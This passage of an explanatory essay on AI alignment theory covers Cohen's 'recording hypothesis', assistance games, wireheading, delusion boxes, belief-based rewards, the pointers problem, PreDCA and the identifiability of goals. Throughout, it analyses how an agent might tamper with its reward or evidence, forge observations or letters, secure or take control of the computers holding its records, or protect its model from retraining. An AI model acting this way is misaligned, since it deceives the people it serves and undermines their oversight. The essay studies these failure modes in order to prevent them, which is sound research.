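where T is 1 if she gets tea and C is 1 if the machine records someone making tea. Both are otherwise 0. The camera has worked every day, so T and C have always had the same value, and reaching for the kettle has been worth w₁ + w₂ more to her than reaching for the coffee machine. Take the Boltzmann-rational human model with β = 2. A person with weights (1, 0), who cares only about tea, reaches for the kettle with probability 0.88. So does a person with weights (0, 1), who cares only about the record, and so does someone who cares equally about both. Her behaviour reveals the sum of the weights but not how it divides between them. On that question the likelihood ratio is 1, as it was for the box and the camera, and the agent keeps whatever odds it started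 with.

### How plausible is the recording hypothesis?

However, Cohen thought an agent would perhaps be a bit more likely to find the proximal model implausible from the outset here than in the case of reward. He didn't explain why in the interview, but the kitchen example suggests a reason.

The simplest recording hypothesis, that she acts in order to be recorded, fits the data badly. The camera would have recorded her whichever drink she made, so a person who only wanted to be recorded would choose at random and reach for the kettle half the time. Each reach for the kettle therefore favours the tea hypothesis by 0.88 to 0.5, or about 1.76 to 1, and ten in a row favour it by about 288 to 1. To fit the data as well as the tea hypothesis, the recording hypothesis has to specify that she wants a record of someone making tea. It then contains everything in the tea hypothesis plus a clause about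 recording. The camera hypothesis about reward didn't have this disadvantage, because "reward is what the camera captures" takes about as many words as "reward is what the box displays".

An advanced agent may be able to state the hypothesis more briefly. If it already has a good model for predicting what this person does next, "she wants the file to contain actions like hers" needs only a pointer to that model, and the hypothesis predicts her choices about as well as the model does. In the case of reward, Cohen similarly argues that once an agent's work requires a detailed model of computers and cameras, one more hypothesis about them adds little complexity.

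The credibility of the recording hypothesis also depends on where the data comes from. Nobody who wrote a letter in 1890 was trying to put text into a computer, but a person who demonstrates a task for a robot does want it recorded, as does a worker paid to produce training data. In Hadfield-Menell's coffee example, the person shows the robot where the spare coffee is kept because the robot is watching. The recording hypothesis is wrong about her because recording is her means rather than her end, but that mistake is easier to make about someone who does act in order to be recorded. The teaching that makes an assistance game more informative than plain IRL therefore also makes the recording hypothesis somewhat more credible.

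### A test with no reward to read

An agent in an assistance game does not observe its reward, so it cannot settle its question as the reward agent could, by holding up a sheet of paper and reading off its reward. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) points out that such an agent may still be unsure at the end how much reward it produced. Cohen told his hosts that the agent would have a similar incentive to test its hypotheses, though the test would look slightly different.

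One possible test is to switch the camera off while she watches and see what she does. If she wants tea, she still reaches for the kettle with probability 0.88. If she wants only the record, the kettle no longer has an advantage, so she reaches for it with probability 0.5. A robot that later finds the kettle warm can multiply the odds that she wants tea by 1.76.

An amended recording hypothesis can explain this result. The robot felt the warmth through a sensor, and the reading went into the same machine as the film. If she wanted some sign of tea-making to reach the machine, we would expect the kettle to be warm. A similar amendment is always possible, because the agent never learns of an act that left no trace in the machine. Each amendment makes the hypothesis more complicated, as the invalid-reward button did, but no observation rules out every version.

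Even so, this test compares well with the sheet of paper. Two trials with the paper turned odds of 50 to 1 for the distal model into odds of 20,000 to 1 against it. Switching off the camera either favours the distal model or, once someone has amended the recording hypothesis, leaves the odds unchanged. A forged film of tea-making wouldn't help the recording hypothesis either, since no reward would follow and the person might ask for her tea. The two cases seem to differ here, although Cohen describes them as generally the same problem. An agent that learns from behaviour can't remove its doubt, but it has no obvious experiment that would convince it of the wrong answer.

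*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) compares an agent that maximises the reward it observes with one that treats observed reward only as evidence about the true reward, and suggests cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) as one way to build the second kind. The paper constructs a class of environments in which both agents do nearly as badly as possible. An agent that cannot learn which situations distort its readings typically ends up preferring whichever reading it most associates with high true reward, and it can be wrong about that reading indefinitely.

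The paper's solution is to let the agent learn about a situation while it is in a different one. Human behaviour makes this possible, because a person who chooses one path over another reveals something about where each path leads. Suppose that two rooms each have a true value of 0 or 1, and that at most one room distorts the robot's readings. In each room, the robot gets readings for both rooms, and both times the kitchen reads 0 and the study reads 1. The robot can trust these values, because they could be wrong only if both rooms distorted its readings. If the robot could assess only the room it was in, it would get the same two numbers, but three answers would be possible: both rooms worth 0, both worth 1, or the kitchen worth 0 and the study 1.

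More generally, suppose that at most q places distort the readings. The agent can then learn the true reward function if it can assess every situation either from a place known to be safe or from more than 2q places, since most of the 2q-plus readings must be right. With two unreliable places and no safe one, it needs five. Without a limit like this, the agent cannot distinguish a world in which nothing is distorted from one in which everything is distorted consistently. The recording hypothesis is consistent in the same way. All the films end up in one machine however many cameras the designers install, so a majority vote among the cameras cannot show whether the person cared about the machine's contents.

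### Ruling it out in advance

The best reply to Cohen makes no appeal to evidence. Write X for the recording hypothesis. By Bayes' rule,

P(X | data) = P(X) × P(data | X) / P(data)

If P(X) is zero, the right-hand side is zero whatever the data are. In an assistance game, the designers choose P(X) when they write down the set Θ of possible goals and the probability of each. If Θ contains only "tea" and "coffee", the robot cannot come to believe that the person wants a recording. It also doesn't have to reconstruct her actions from a film, because the game is defined so that it observes them directly. A robot that solves this game exactly therefore has no uncertainty about recordings that could affect its actions.

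In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) use causal diagrams to analyse this kind of design. They call it direct learning, since the agent tries to optimise the intended reward function and treats whatever the user provides as evidence about it. By definition, such an agent cannot tamper with its reward function. One assumption of their analysis is that the user's data does not directly influence the rewards. The recording hypothesis amounts to the claim that it does.

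A similar exclusion would serve a reward agent less well. If the agent gave the proximal model zero probability and then saw the paper held up, it would have to blame a fault in the camera, and blame another fault every time the reward again matched the paper. A popular account of the argument, The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, allows for agents with "strong innate convictions" about such details, but this agent would keep receiving rewards that its conviction explains poorly. Keeping the goal out of the reward channel, as an assistance game does, has the advantage that no reward ever arrives to contradict the designers' choice.

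In narrow tasks, the exclusion also takes no effort. *AssistanceZero* trains an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft. If the assistant makes the walls too tall and the player breaks one of the extra blocks, the assistant works out the right height and removes the rest. It is inferring which house the player wants, so a log of the player's moves isn't among the possible answers.

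But the guarantee applies only to exact solutions. Under Bayes' rule, a goal with zero probability stays at zero, but applying the rule to every possible goal is infeasible in a large game, so practical systems approximate. A theorem about the exact calculation does not automatically hold for a neural network that imitates the results of Bayes' rule on its training games. A guarantee about performance would not fill this gap either. The algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues are proven to limit how far the players' total payoff over T rounds falls short of a fraction 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible total. This shortfall grows no faster than T to the power 3/4. The bound on the average shortfall per round therefore shrinks as T grows, although cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds. An assistant that gave up a ten-thousandth of the value in every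 round to protect a recording could easily satisfy this guarantee.

### The cost of a zero

Designers who exclude a goal in this way learn nothing about the person, because they decide that she doesn't care about the file before the robot has seen her do anything. They are probably right, but if they are wrong, the robot can never find out, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

Sometimes they would be wrong, because people do care about some recordings. They want their wedding videos kept, and a hospital wants its patient records intact. A general assistant therefore cannot treat every recording as worthless. It has to give weight to a couple's wedding video and none to the file through which it learns about the couple, even if both are on the same disk. But the couple might also want the assistant to keep that file, perhaps as a record of its mistakes. The assistant should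 therefore exclude only the value that the file would have as a substitute for what the couple want, rather than everything about the file.

In the kitchen, the designers could do this by setting w₂ to zero, because they had written the formula and knew what C stood for. In a general agent, Θ might cover every way of valuing every feature of the world, including the machine itself. If the agent has learned those features, nobody has labelled one of them "the file that my evidence comes from". The designers would have to find it, along with the film behind it, the signal on the wire and the contents of memory. If they set the weight on the file to zero but overlooked the signal on the wire, the data would still fit a goal about that signal.

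The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) observes that most methods for learning from feedback implicitly place the people who give it outside the agent's environment, and that manipulation and tampering occur when a supposedly external feedback mechanism becomes part of that environment. The survey credits CIRL with including those people in the environment as fellow agents. But CIRL as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined it adds only the people, not the camera or the file. A later variant, described in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), allows for an assistant that interferes with observations.

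A defender of assistance games can fairly answer that every learner needs a prior, and that a prior is supposed to exclude absurd goals. But then whoever writes the prior has to point the agent at the person. Everitt and colleagues noted in 2019 that a causal diagram is accurate only if it has the causal relationships right, and that it describes an agent that "knows" the framework it is facing, either because someone designed the agent for that framework or because earlier training prepared it. Cohen's argument, however, is about agents that have to work out for themselves where their evidence comes from.

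### The human model is a stipulation too

Besides the prior, the robot needs a human model, which describes how people's goals lead to their behaviour. Everitt and colleagues explain in the 2021 paper that the robot can't learn this model from experience, so it can't discover for itself how people who care about records behave differently from people who care about tea. It would need cases in which it knew both the goal and the behaviour, but in the paper's setup it never observes the true goal or the rewards that follow from it. The designers have to specify the human model themselves, and the robot's conclusions are highly sensitive to what they choose.

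The camera test relied on such a choice. The warm kettle favoured tea by 1.76 because of the assumption that someone who wanted only a record would choose at random once the camera was off. If the assumption had been that such a person makes tea anyway, out of habit, the warm kettle would have been little or no evidence for tea.

Everitt and colleagues point out a further gap in the usual assumption that people are Boltzmann-rational. The assumption describes only data that a person produced while pursuing a goal, and there's no reason why data the agent has altered should look like anyone's rational choice. Suppose the kitchen robot makes ten copies of one recorded reach for the kettle. If its model treats every entry as a separate choice by a Boltzmann-rational person, each copy multiplies the odds on tea by e², and the ten together multiply them by about 485 million. The copies contain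 no new information about her, so the correct factor is 1. The robot could apply that factor only if its model allowed for entries that she didn't make. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) warns that any method of learning values from a control signal carries this kind of risk, because the agent could manipulate its own sensory data to learn a utility function that is easier to satisfy.

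For the human model to account for altered entries, the designers would have to describe the film, the software and the file, and what the robot can do to each. A robot with that description can discount its own copies. But it also has a detailed model of the recording, so the designers can no longer exclude goals about the recording by leaving it out of the model and must exclude them explicitly.

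### Odds of 999 to 1

Giving the recording hypothesis a small probability might work as well as giving it zero. To test this with invented figures, suppose an agent considers it 999 times likelier that the person wants what she seems to want than that she wants the recording. If each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's prior, ten extra bits would produce roughly these odds. While serving her well, the agent can also secure the recording by making sure that human-like actions will keep arriving in the file whatever happens. Doing so reduces the value it could otherwise provide by a fraction of 0.0001. If the recording hypothesis is true, securing the recording gains 1 unit, as much as the entire intended value.

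| Plan | Value if she wants what she seems to want (probability 0.999) | Value if she wants the recording (probability 0.001) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve her only | 1 | 0 | 0.9990 |
| Serve her and secure the recording | 0.9999 | 1 | 0.9999 |

The agent secures the recording because the expected gain, 0.001, is about ten times the expected loss, which is just under 0.0001. Further observations need not change this result, because some version of the recording hypothesis always fits what the agent sees.

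Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem about acting on the average describes the same behaviour in another way. Here the average has a weight of 0.999 on what she seems to want and 0.001 on the recording. An agent that slightly doubts the goal acts the same as an agent that is certain she cares slightly about the file.

The probabilities of the different versions of the recording hypothesis also add up. If the agent assigns a probability of 0.001 to each of four versions (the film, the wire, the file and the memory), then a single action that secures the whole machine serves all four and gains 0.004.

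### What would stop the agent

A prior of exactly zero would stop the agent from securing the recording, but it has the difficulties already described. With the other figures unchanged, a smaller nonzero prior would stop the agent only if the odds against the hypothesis exceeded 10,000 to 1. If a more capable agent could secure the recording while giving up only a hundredth as much, the odds would have to exceed a million to 1.

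The break-even odds also depend on the scale used for the recording's value. The example assumes a value of 1, but the person's behaviour doesn't determine how a unit of tea compares with a unit of recording when the units belong to rival accounts of what she wants. If the recording could gain 1,000 units, the break-even odds would be 10 million to 1. Designers could cap its value at a thousandth of a unit, which would have the same effect as making the hypothesis about the recording a thousand times less likely. But they would first have to identify which goals are about the recording, which was the original difficulty.

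A large enough conflict with the intended goal would also stop the agent. At 999 to 1, it will sacrifice at most about a thousandth of the intended value for the recording. That limit allows copying the file to a second disk but rules out taking over the world, provided that the human model correctly implies how much people would mind. This makes the agent far less dangerous than a reward maximiser that has run its test. According to The Conversation, such a maximiser would compete with people for every joule of usable energy to protect its camera. In Cohen's example, extra protection cuts the risk of losing the reward from one in a million to one in ten million. The doubtful agent multiplies that gain by 0.001, so it values the protection at less than a billionth of the intended value. The remaining danger lies in steps that people cannot undo but that seem to the agent to sacrifice almost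 none of the intended value, such as taking permanent control of the computers the recording depends on while continuing to serve everyone well. Whether the agent counts people's loss of control as a harm again depends on the human model.

Finally, an agent might not maximise expected value at all, though some alternatives don't help. An agent that chose the plan with the best worst case would still secure the recording, since the worst outcome in the table is 0 without securing it and 0.9999 with it. Cohen's pessimistic agent considers only the more plausible models, so it may drop the recording hypothesis, and it asks a human mentor to act in its place when every option looks bad. Both features would make it less likely to seize a machine. The result still depends on how many models the agent includes, because a set broad enough to include a model predicting a bad outcome for every novel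 action may also include the recording hypothesis.

Cohen prefers imitation learning, in which the agent predicts what a person would do and does that. The agent doesn't need to decide what her actions were for, so the two hypotheses never compete, but it also can't do much better than she would. He recommends a compromise from a paper by Jessica Taylor called *quantilization*, in which the agent imitates a person but draws only from, say, the best tenth of what she might do. If people never seize recordings, an exact quantilizer never does so either. But a good imitator is always slightly unsure what a person would do in a new situation, and might give some strange action a one-in-a-million chance because it can't rule that action out. Cohen points out that if the quantilizer selects the best one in a trillion, such actions are as available to it as normal ones, and it becomes a plain optimiser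 again. He has worked on an imitator that gives probability only to actions it is confident a human would take, and asks for more demonstrations when it isn't confident enough.

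## Can an agent be made to refer to the principal and not to its record of the principal?

Imitators and quantilizers avoid the question of what a person's actions were for. Other proposals address it, and try to define the goal in terms of the person herself, regardless of what the camera films or the file contains.

### Scoring a history

Daniel Dewey proposed one of the earliest designs in 2011. His *value learner* starts with a probability for each of many possible utility functions, which do the job that reward functions do in an assistance game. It also has a rule for revising those probabilities in the light of its *interaction history*, the complete list of its actions and observations. The essay *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates the design with a drone that brings someone a sandwich and must choose between her home and her workplace. The drone considers every history that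 could follow, and gives each plan the value

V(plan) = Σ_h P(h | plan) × Σ_U P(U | h) × U(h)

P(h | plan) is the probability that the plan leads to history h. U(h) is how good h is according to utility function U, and P(U | h) is the weight U would have after h. Suppose the drone can phone her first. If she answers "at home", nearly all the weight goes to the utility function that favours a delivery there, so phoning and then flying scores well, and the drone needs no reward signal.

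But U(h) and P(U | h) both take h as their input, and h is the agent's own record. The "home" utility function scores a list of observations that ends with a sandwich on a familiar doorstep, and a convincing picture of the doorstep would produce the same list. The weights P(U | h) depend on the words the drone hears, no matter who speaks them. No term in the formula refers to the woman who ordered lunch. Only the rule P(U | h) connects the drone to her, and the drone's designers have to specify that rule in advance for every possible history. If the rule is poor, the agent may gain by manipulating its own evidence. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) worked out when some types of agent face this problem.

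Nobody could run the calculation as written, because a 20-step errand with ten possible actions and ten possible observations at each step has 10^40 histories. AssistanceZero, the Minecraft assistant, approximates a related calculation.

### Scoring the world behind the observations

Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) proposes computing value from the agent's model of the world instead of from its raw observations. The proposal is meant to address the *delusion box*, a device that an agent builds around itself to feed itself whatever observations score highest. An agent that scores its observations gains by building one, but an agent that scores its model does not, because an accurate model represents the agent inside the box and the world outside as no better than before.

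In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard compares this with his reasons for not becoming a methamphetamine addict. He can predict that addiction would make him stop valuing his health and family, and he judges that future by what he values now.

The designers have to know a good deal about the environment beforehand, because they must write specifications before the agent has learned its model and hope to match them to structures in the model later. Hibbard acknowledged that such specifications are assumptions about the environment and that the method would fail in an arbitrary one, though he expected it to work for machines built to act in the physical world. The model must also be accurate. A man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself, and an agent with a bad model will likewise fail in simpler ways first, so Hibbard wasn't much troubled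 by this requirement.

Everitt and colleagues turned Hibbard's idea into *belief-based rewards*. Many agents keep a *belief state*, a running summary of whatever in their history helps them predict their next observations. It might be a probability for each possible state of the world. A belief-based reward function takes this summary as its input, so observations matter only because they keep the summary accurate.

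Their example is a small grid in which an agent earns reward for pushing diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. The agent sees only four squares at a time. It can also visit a square that in effect tapes a picture of a diamond to its camera lens, and the picture stays there as the agent moves. If reward depends on the latest view, the best plan is to tape a fake diamond over each of the four squares and walk to the goal area. But a fifth picture makes all of them fall off, and the agent sees the real squares again. To predict that view, the agent's model has to represent where the real diamond is. A reward function based on the model can therefore reward moving the real diamond.

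The example depends on the tape coming off. If it were permanent, no later observation would depend on the real diamond, so representing the diamond would not help a model trained only to predict observations. Everitt and colleagues therefore require that observations sometimes reveal how the task is going. They also point out that a belief state cannot contain more information than the history it summarises. In principle, then, a reward function that reads the whole history could capture any task that a belief-based one can. The belief state is more convenient because a single number in it might represent "diamond in the goal area", but someone still has to identify that number.

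That requirement creates the method's main weakness. Suppose an agent is 90 per cent confident that the world is in state 1 and not state 2, and its model stores this as (0.9, 0.1). After further training, the model stores the same opinion as (0.1, 0.9). The reward function still reads the first number, because that number used to stand for state 1, so it gives a reward of 0.9 before the training and 0.1 after it. From then on the agent gets more reward by bringing about state 2, so its goal has reversed even though neither the world nor the agent's opinion of it has changed.

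An agent that foresees this and cares about its present goal has a reason to protect its model from further training, or to rewrite its reward function to match the new model. Designers can remove that motive by having the agent plan as though it would always use its present model. Everitt and colleagues show that such an agent has no reason to influence later models if the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. But planning this way does not correct a reward function that misreads the new model, so someone has to repair the function after each such change. Their analysis of the grid was theoretical, and in 2021 they wrote that the next step was to develop practical algorithms and run experiments.

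### A current goal and a pointer to an unknown one

Hibbard's comparison with addiction concerns a goal that the agent already has. In a series of posts about stable pointers to value, Abram Demski separated this case from the harder one in which the agent still has to learn its goal.

If an agent already has a goal, it can evaluate plans with its present utility function. Suppose its goal is to make tea, and one plan is to rewire the evaluator so that it always outputs 10. A reward maximiser predicts an output of 10 and scores the plan at 10. Demski describes an alternative, which he credits to Dewey and calls an *observation-utility agent*. It runs the present evaluator on the predicted outcome, which contains no tea, and scores the plan at 0. An agent that seizes control of its own reward is usually said to be *wireheading*. Demski calls this version the "easy problem" because changing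 the order of the calculation removes the incentive.

Pointing at a goal that nobody has written down is harder. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, a 2021 essay by Demski, calls a short specification that does this a *compressed pointer*. It is roughly "find out what these people want and help them get it", so the agent can share people's aims without a full description of them. Assistance games take this approach. Evaluating plans by the current goal helps less here, because the current goal doesn't specify what people want. The designers must define that, and Demski warns that most definitions, such as how much the person likes the plan, leave the agent something to manipulate.

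*Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) considers an attempt to specify a goal through examples. Demski imagines teaching a system to build bridges. If a classifier learns to recognise successful bridge-building from camera images, the system can satisfy it by playing a video of a bridge in front of the camera. The trainers can add such videos to the training set as negative examples, but they can't list every trick in advance, particularly if the rest of the system keeps learning while the classifier stays fixed.

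The system could therefore first learn a model of the world just by predicting, and the trainers could then train the classifier on states of that model. A new trick should then fail because the model contains no new bridge. The trainers could also handle the reversed numbers by refitting the classifier to the original examples when the model changes, so that it learns to read the second number instead of the first.

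Unfortunately, people had to label those examples. The hypothesis that "building a bridge" means "a situation that someone recorded for this system and labelled as bridge-building" always fits the labels at least as well as the intended meaning. Negative examples can't rule it out, because no example can be labelled both positive and negative.

In one respect this is worse than the recording of the kitchen, where behaviour fitted both hypotheses equally well. Labellers make mistakes. Suppose they mislabel 20 of 1,000 examples. Under the intended meaning these are errors, and with an assumed error rate of 2 per cent, the whole set of labels has a probability of about 2 to the power −141. The hypothesis about labels predicts all 1,000 with certainty. If the prior again halves with each extra bit, the intended meaning remains more probable only if it is at least 141 bits simpler than its rival.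 With more examples at the same error rate, it would have to be simpler still.

Demski suggested having people judge the system's hypotheses as well as the examples. They might classify imaginary cases, such as a world with a bridge in it and nobody around to label anything. That bridge counts under the intended meaning but not under the hypothesis about labels. He was not sure exactly how the scheme should work, and it would require the system to explain what it has learned in terms people understand, which he considered a large problem in itself. One reader was frustrated that training the classifier on the model's states came with no guarantee, and wondered whether the approach was still close to correct. Demski replied that he also felt it should work, if only people could tell the system what mistake it was making, but he thought such failures do require a change in the feedback.

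### Wanting things that the agent's model lacks

The bridge example assumes that a state of the agent's model either contains a bridge or doesn't. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) questions whether this holds for most of what people value.

People's senses receive light and sound, from which they infer trees, cars and other people. A quantity that someone infers without observing it directly is a *latent variable*, and Wentworth's claim is that human values are functions of latent variables in the human's own model. He writes the person as an ideal reasoner who picks the action a that maximises

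E[u(X) | a]

where X stands for the variables in her model, u for her utility function and E for the average over her uncertainty. Her behaviour depends on this average, but what she wants is a high value of u(X) itself. She may hope that a friend who vanished ten years ago is living happily somewhere, and she may never find out. An agent that served her estimate could forge a letter from the friend.

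Wentworth describes an AI that shows someone pictures from possible worlds and asks her to rank the worlds. She ranks a world low when its news broadcasts show mass graves, but she doesn't notice the killings in worlds where no broadcast covers them. The AI concludes that she prefers unreported genocides to reported ones. It has again mistaken evidence about the goal for the goal itself, although here the evidence is the person's own impressions.

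Asking her to rank the AI's actions instead wouldn't be enough. She would need to foresee all their effects, using an accurate model in which the actions make sense, and a premodern thinker's model might not have included the idea of genetic engineering. Her choices also can't reveal how much she values the happiness of people her choices don't affect.

An agent that wants to help therefore has two unattractive options. It can use her model, in which u makes sense but the predictions may be poor, or its own better model, in which the things she values may not appear. Some surely will, such as trees, which any good predictor would notice because examining one tree gives information about others. Ghosts probably correspond to nothing, and it is unclear what an agent should do for someone who wants the ghosts of her ancestors to be happy. The *pointers problem* is to say which things in the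 world, if any, correspond to the variables in someone's model. Wentworth considered it the main conceptual barrier to alignment at the time, except for systems that purely imitate people. His essay defines the problem but offers no method for solving it. It also simplifies the problem by assuming an ideal reasoner who has no irrationality and a clean boundary between herself and the world.

Demski used depression to illustrate the difficulty. Many psychologists believe depression is a set of conditions that reinforce one another, not a single hidden cause. Suppose people want depression gone, and an AI understands all of these conditions but has no variable for "depression". The AI shouldn't aim to convince people that depression is gone, and it would do poor work if it adopted their cruder theory.

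Wentworth's picture suggests translating from one model to the other. Demski doubted that a good translation always exists, and wanted an agent that fails gracefully when there is none. He proposed that the agent use whichever models people would trust to track what they care about. For example, someone can believe that a psychiatrist judges depression better than she does, even if she couldn't follow the psychiatrist's theory. The agent's estimates should correlate with the truth as she conceives of it rather than with her own estimates, because the agent could make her estimates match its own by deceiving her.

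A related suggestion is to give the agent the person's prior as well as her utility function. From her point of view, an agent with exactly her values could still be dangerous if it had its own beliefs, because it might act on one she considers false, such as that the moon is made of cheese. If she would trust a machine-learned model after seeing its track record, an agent that started from her prior would come to trust it too. But few people would want an AI to inherit human prejudices, so the prior would have to be one that people endorse on reflection, and someone would have to work out what that is.

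### Finding the principal in the agent's own past

Wentworth set aside the fact that agents are part of the world they reason about. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) survey the obstacles that arise when theorists account for this fact. Traditional models treat an agent as separate from its environment, able to model that environment in every detail without needing to reason about itself.

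Vanessa Kosoy's 2022 proposal PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance) uses the agent's place in the world. It rests on *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, her theory of agents that regard themselves as programs running somewhere in a physical universe. "Infra-Bayesian" means that a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, with the agent planning for the worst of them. "Physicalism" means that utility depends on the state of the universe and on which computations are running in it, not on what the agent observes. For any hypothesis about the universe, the theory defines which programs are running, and it can treat a person as one of them.

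The AI first looks for its *precursors*. An agent is a precursor if the AI's code would never have run had that agent acted differently in some way. One example is a programmer who could have declined to start the AI. The AI's causal history therefore fixes the reference, and forging a film or editing a file cannot change that history.

Far too many agents meet that condition, including the programmer's parents and any rival who could have stopped the project. The second step therefore classifies the precursors and picks out the people to serve. It also discards hypotheses in which some precursor is clearly not a person, an animal or an earlier AI, because in those hypotheses the agent probably lives in someone's simulation.

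Then the agent infers what the chosen people want. It gives each candidate utility function U, for a person who runs program H, a weight proportional to

2^(−K(U)) / P(a random policy does at least as well as H by the standard of U)

K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest description of U. The formula favours goals that are simple and that H serves much better than chance. Suppose "she wants tea" takes 20 bits, and one random policy in 2^30 would get tea as reliably as she does. The weight is then 2^10, or 1,024. "She wants nothing in particular" might take only 5 bits, but every policy satisfies it equally well, so its weight is 1/32. The tea hypothesis therefore gets 32,768 times as much weight. "She wants to avoid tea" gets the least weight of the three, because its description is about as long as that of the tea hypothesis and almost any policy would avoid tea better than she does.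 Finally, the agent combines the utility functions of the people it has chosen and acts to maximise the result.

The formula applies to a program, and a program has a definite response to every input, including those it never received. In the kitchen, a person who wants tea and a person who wants a record of tea-making act alike while the camera works and differently when it is off. If the agent knew which program the person was running, it would know what she does in both cases without touching the camera. But it has to infer the program from its records, and two programs that differ only when the camera is off fit the old film equally well, so the agent must again rely on its prior to choose between them. It may be better placed to make this choice, since anything it knows about brains or evolution is evidence about which programs people are likely to be running.

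The designers must supply that prior in advance, along with a rule for recognising people among the precursors and a way to combine their utility functions. Critics have objected that, in the underlying theory, an additional computation can never make things worse. Most people would disagree if the computation were a simulated mind in agony. Infra-Bayesian physicalism can describe agents whose goals depend on things they never observe, but it is unclear whether human beings are such agents. PreDCA as Kosoy outlined it is a mathematical specification that cannot be run as a program, because no algorithm can compute K(U) for every U. An implementation would need a workable substitute for K(U).

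## What must be assumed about the principal for behaviour to reveal a goal?

Even if one of these proposals works, and the agent's goal concerns the person in the kitchen rather than the film of her, the agent still has to infer what she wants from her behaviour. A goal is *identifiable* if an observer could in principle collect enough data to single it out, apart from differences that don't matter. Whether her goal is identifiable depends mostly on what the designers assume about her.

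### Rewards that explain anything

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell analysed a very favourable case in which the observer knows what the person would do in every situation and that her behaviour is optimal. They characterised the full set of reward functions that fit such behaviour, and the set is large. A reward function belongs to it if, under that function, no other action would serve her better in any state. The function that is zero everywhere always qualifies, because it makes all actions equally good. So does a function that rewards her only for doing exactly what she does. If she makes tea at four o'clock, she might want tea, have no preference, or want to go through those particular movements.

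One way to choose among the reward functions that fit the observed behaviour is to take the one that most clearly separates that behaviour from its alternatives. This excludes a reward of zero everywhere, which would make all behaviour equally good. But the data give no reason to prefer a clear separation, so using this rule amounts to assuming that people care a good deal about the choices they make.

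The Boltzmann-rational human model also excludes zero. Someone who wanted nothing would choose at random, so a person who reaches for the kettle 88 times in 100 must care about something, and how often she picks the worse option indicates how much worse it is. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out what remains unknown about a close relative of this person, who also gets some value from varying her actions. (This is Samuel Cohen, a mathematician, and not the Michael Cohen of the box and the camera.) Let π(a | s) be the probability that she takes action a in state s. Let v(s) be how good it is for her to be in state s, counting everything she expects to follow. For any choice of v whatever, exactly one reward function produces both her behaviour and those values:

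f(s, a) = (1/β)·log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ·Σ T(s′ | s, a)·v(s′)

The sum is over the possible next states s′. Counting unknowns gives the same result. In a kitchen with 100 states and five actions, the reward function has 500 numbers. The five action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so her behaviour gives only four independent numbers per state, or 400 in total. This leaves 100 numbers undetermined, one for each state.

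Two different accounts of what a person wants can predict the same behaviour. Suppose a person on a sofa can stay there or set off for the kitchen. In the kitchen she can make tea, wait or walk back, and making tea ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9. On the first account, she gains 1 from making tea and nothing from anything else. On the second, she gains 0.9 from setting off and nothing from tea, and she loses 0.1 for each step she waits in the kitchen and 1 for walking back. On both accounts, setting off from the sofa is worth 0.9, and staying for one more step first is worth 0.81. In the kitchen, making tea beats waiting by 0.1 and walking back by 0.19 on both. A Boltzmann-rational person therefore behaves identically whichever account is true, so watching her can't reveal whether she likes tea or likes setting off to get it.

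### What a second environment adds

If the kitchen door is locked, setting off leaves her on the sofa. She then has no reason to keep trying the handle if she wants tea, but if she likes setting off, she gains 0.9 each time and will keep trying for ever.

Observing someone with the same tastes but less patience would also help. With a discount factor of 0.5 and β of 2, her sister would set off at the first opportunity with probability 0.62 if the sisters share a taste for tea, and 0.71 if they share a taste for setting off.

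Cao and colleagues proved in general that if two people share a reward function but differ enough in their discount factors or environments, their behaviour identifies the reward function up to an added constant, which affects no decision. *Shaping* a reward function means adding a bonus for reaching certain states and subtracting it on leaving them, which is how the second account of the woman on the sofa came from the first. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition in these terms, saying that identification fails if one such bonus in the first environment and a different one in the second would produce the same shaped reward. In the kitchen with 100 states, the two bonuses would have to satisfy 500 equations with 200 unknowns, so they usually can't.

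Observing one person may be enough to infer her goal if she is working towards a deadline. Her last few choices depend mostly on immediate reward, while her earlier ones also depend on future reward, so the observer can separate the two kinds of reward by watching her at different distances from the deadline. The observer must know how much she values the final state and that her tastes stay constant until she reaches it. Her actions must also be varied enough to lead through different combinations of states.

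These results require the observer to know both people's discount factors, the value of β and what their actions lead to. The observer must also know that the two people want the same thing before knowing what either of them wants. If the two environments are nearly alike, a small error in estimating how often people choose each action becomes a large error in the inferred reward function.

### Ambiguity that doesn't matter

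An agent often doesn't need the exact reward function. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) compared the ambiguity each kind of evidence leaves with the ambiguity each use can tolerate. They found that most data sources are good enough for computing an optimal policy in the environment where people produced the data. For example, an agent that wants to act optimally for the woman on the sofa, in her own flat and with her own discount factor, can use either account of her tastes, because both recommend fetching the tea.

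Comparisons from a person who never makes a mistake reveal only the order of her preferences. If she always prefers tea to water and water to coffee, her answers don't show whether she would take an even gamble between tea and coffee over a certain glass of water. An agent whose actions have uncertain results needs to know this. A person with Boltzmann noise reveals more, because she picks the worse of two options more often the closer they are in value. With unlimited comparisons of every possible piece of behaviour, her answers determine the reward for everything that can happen.

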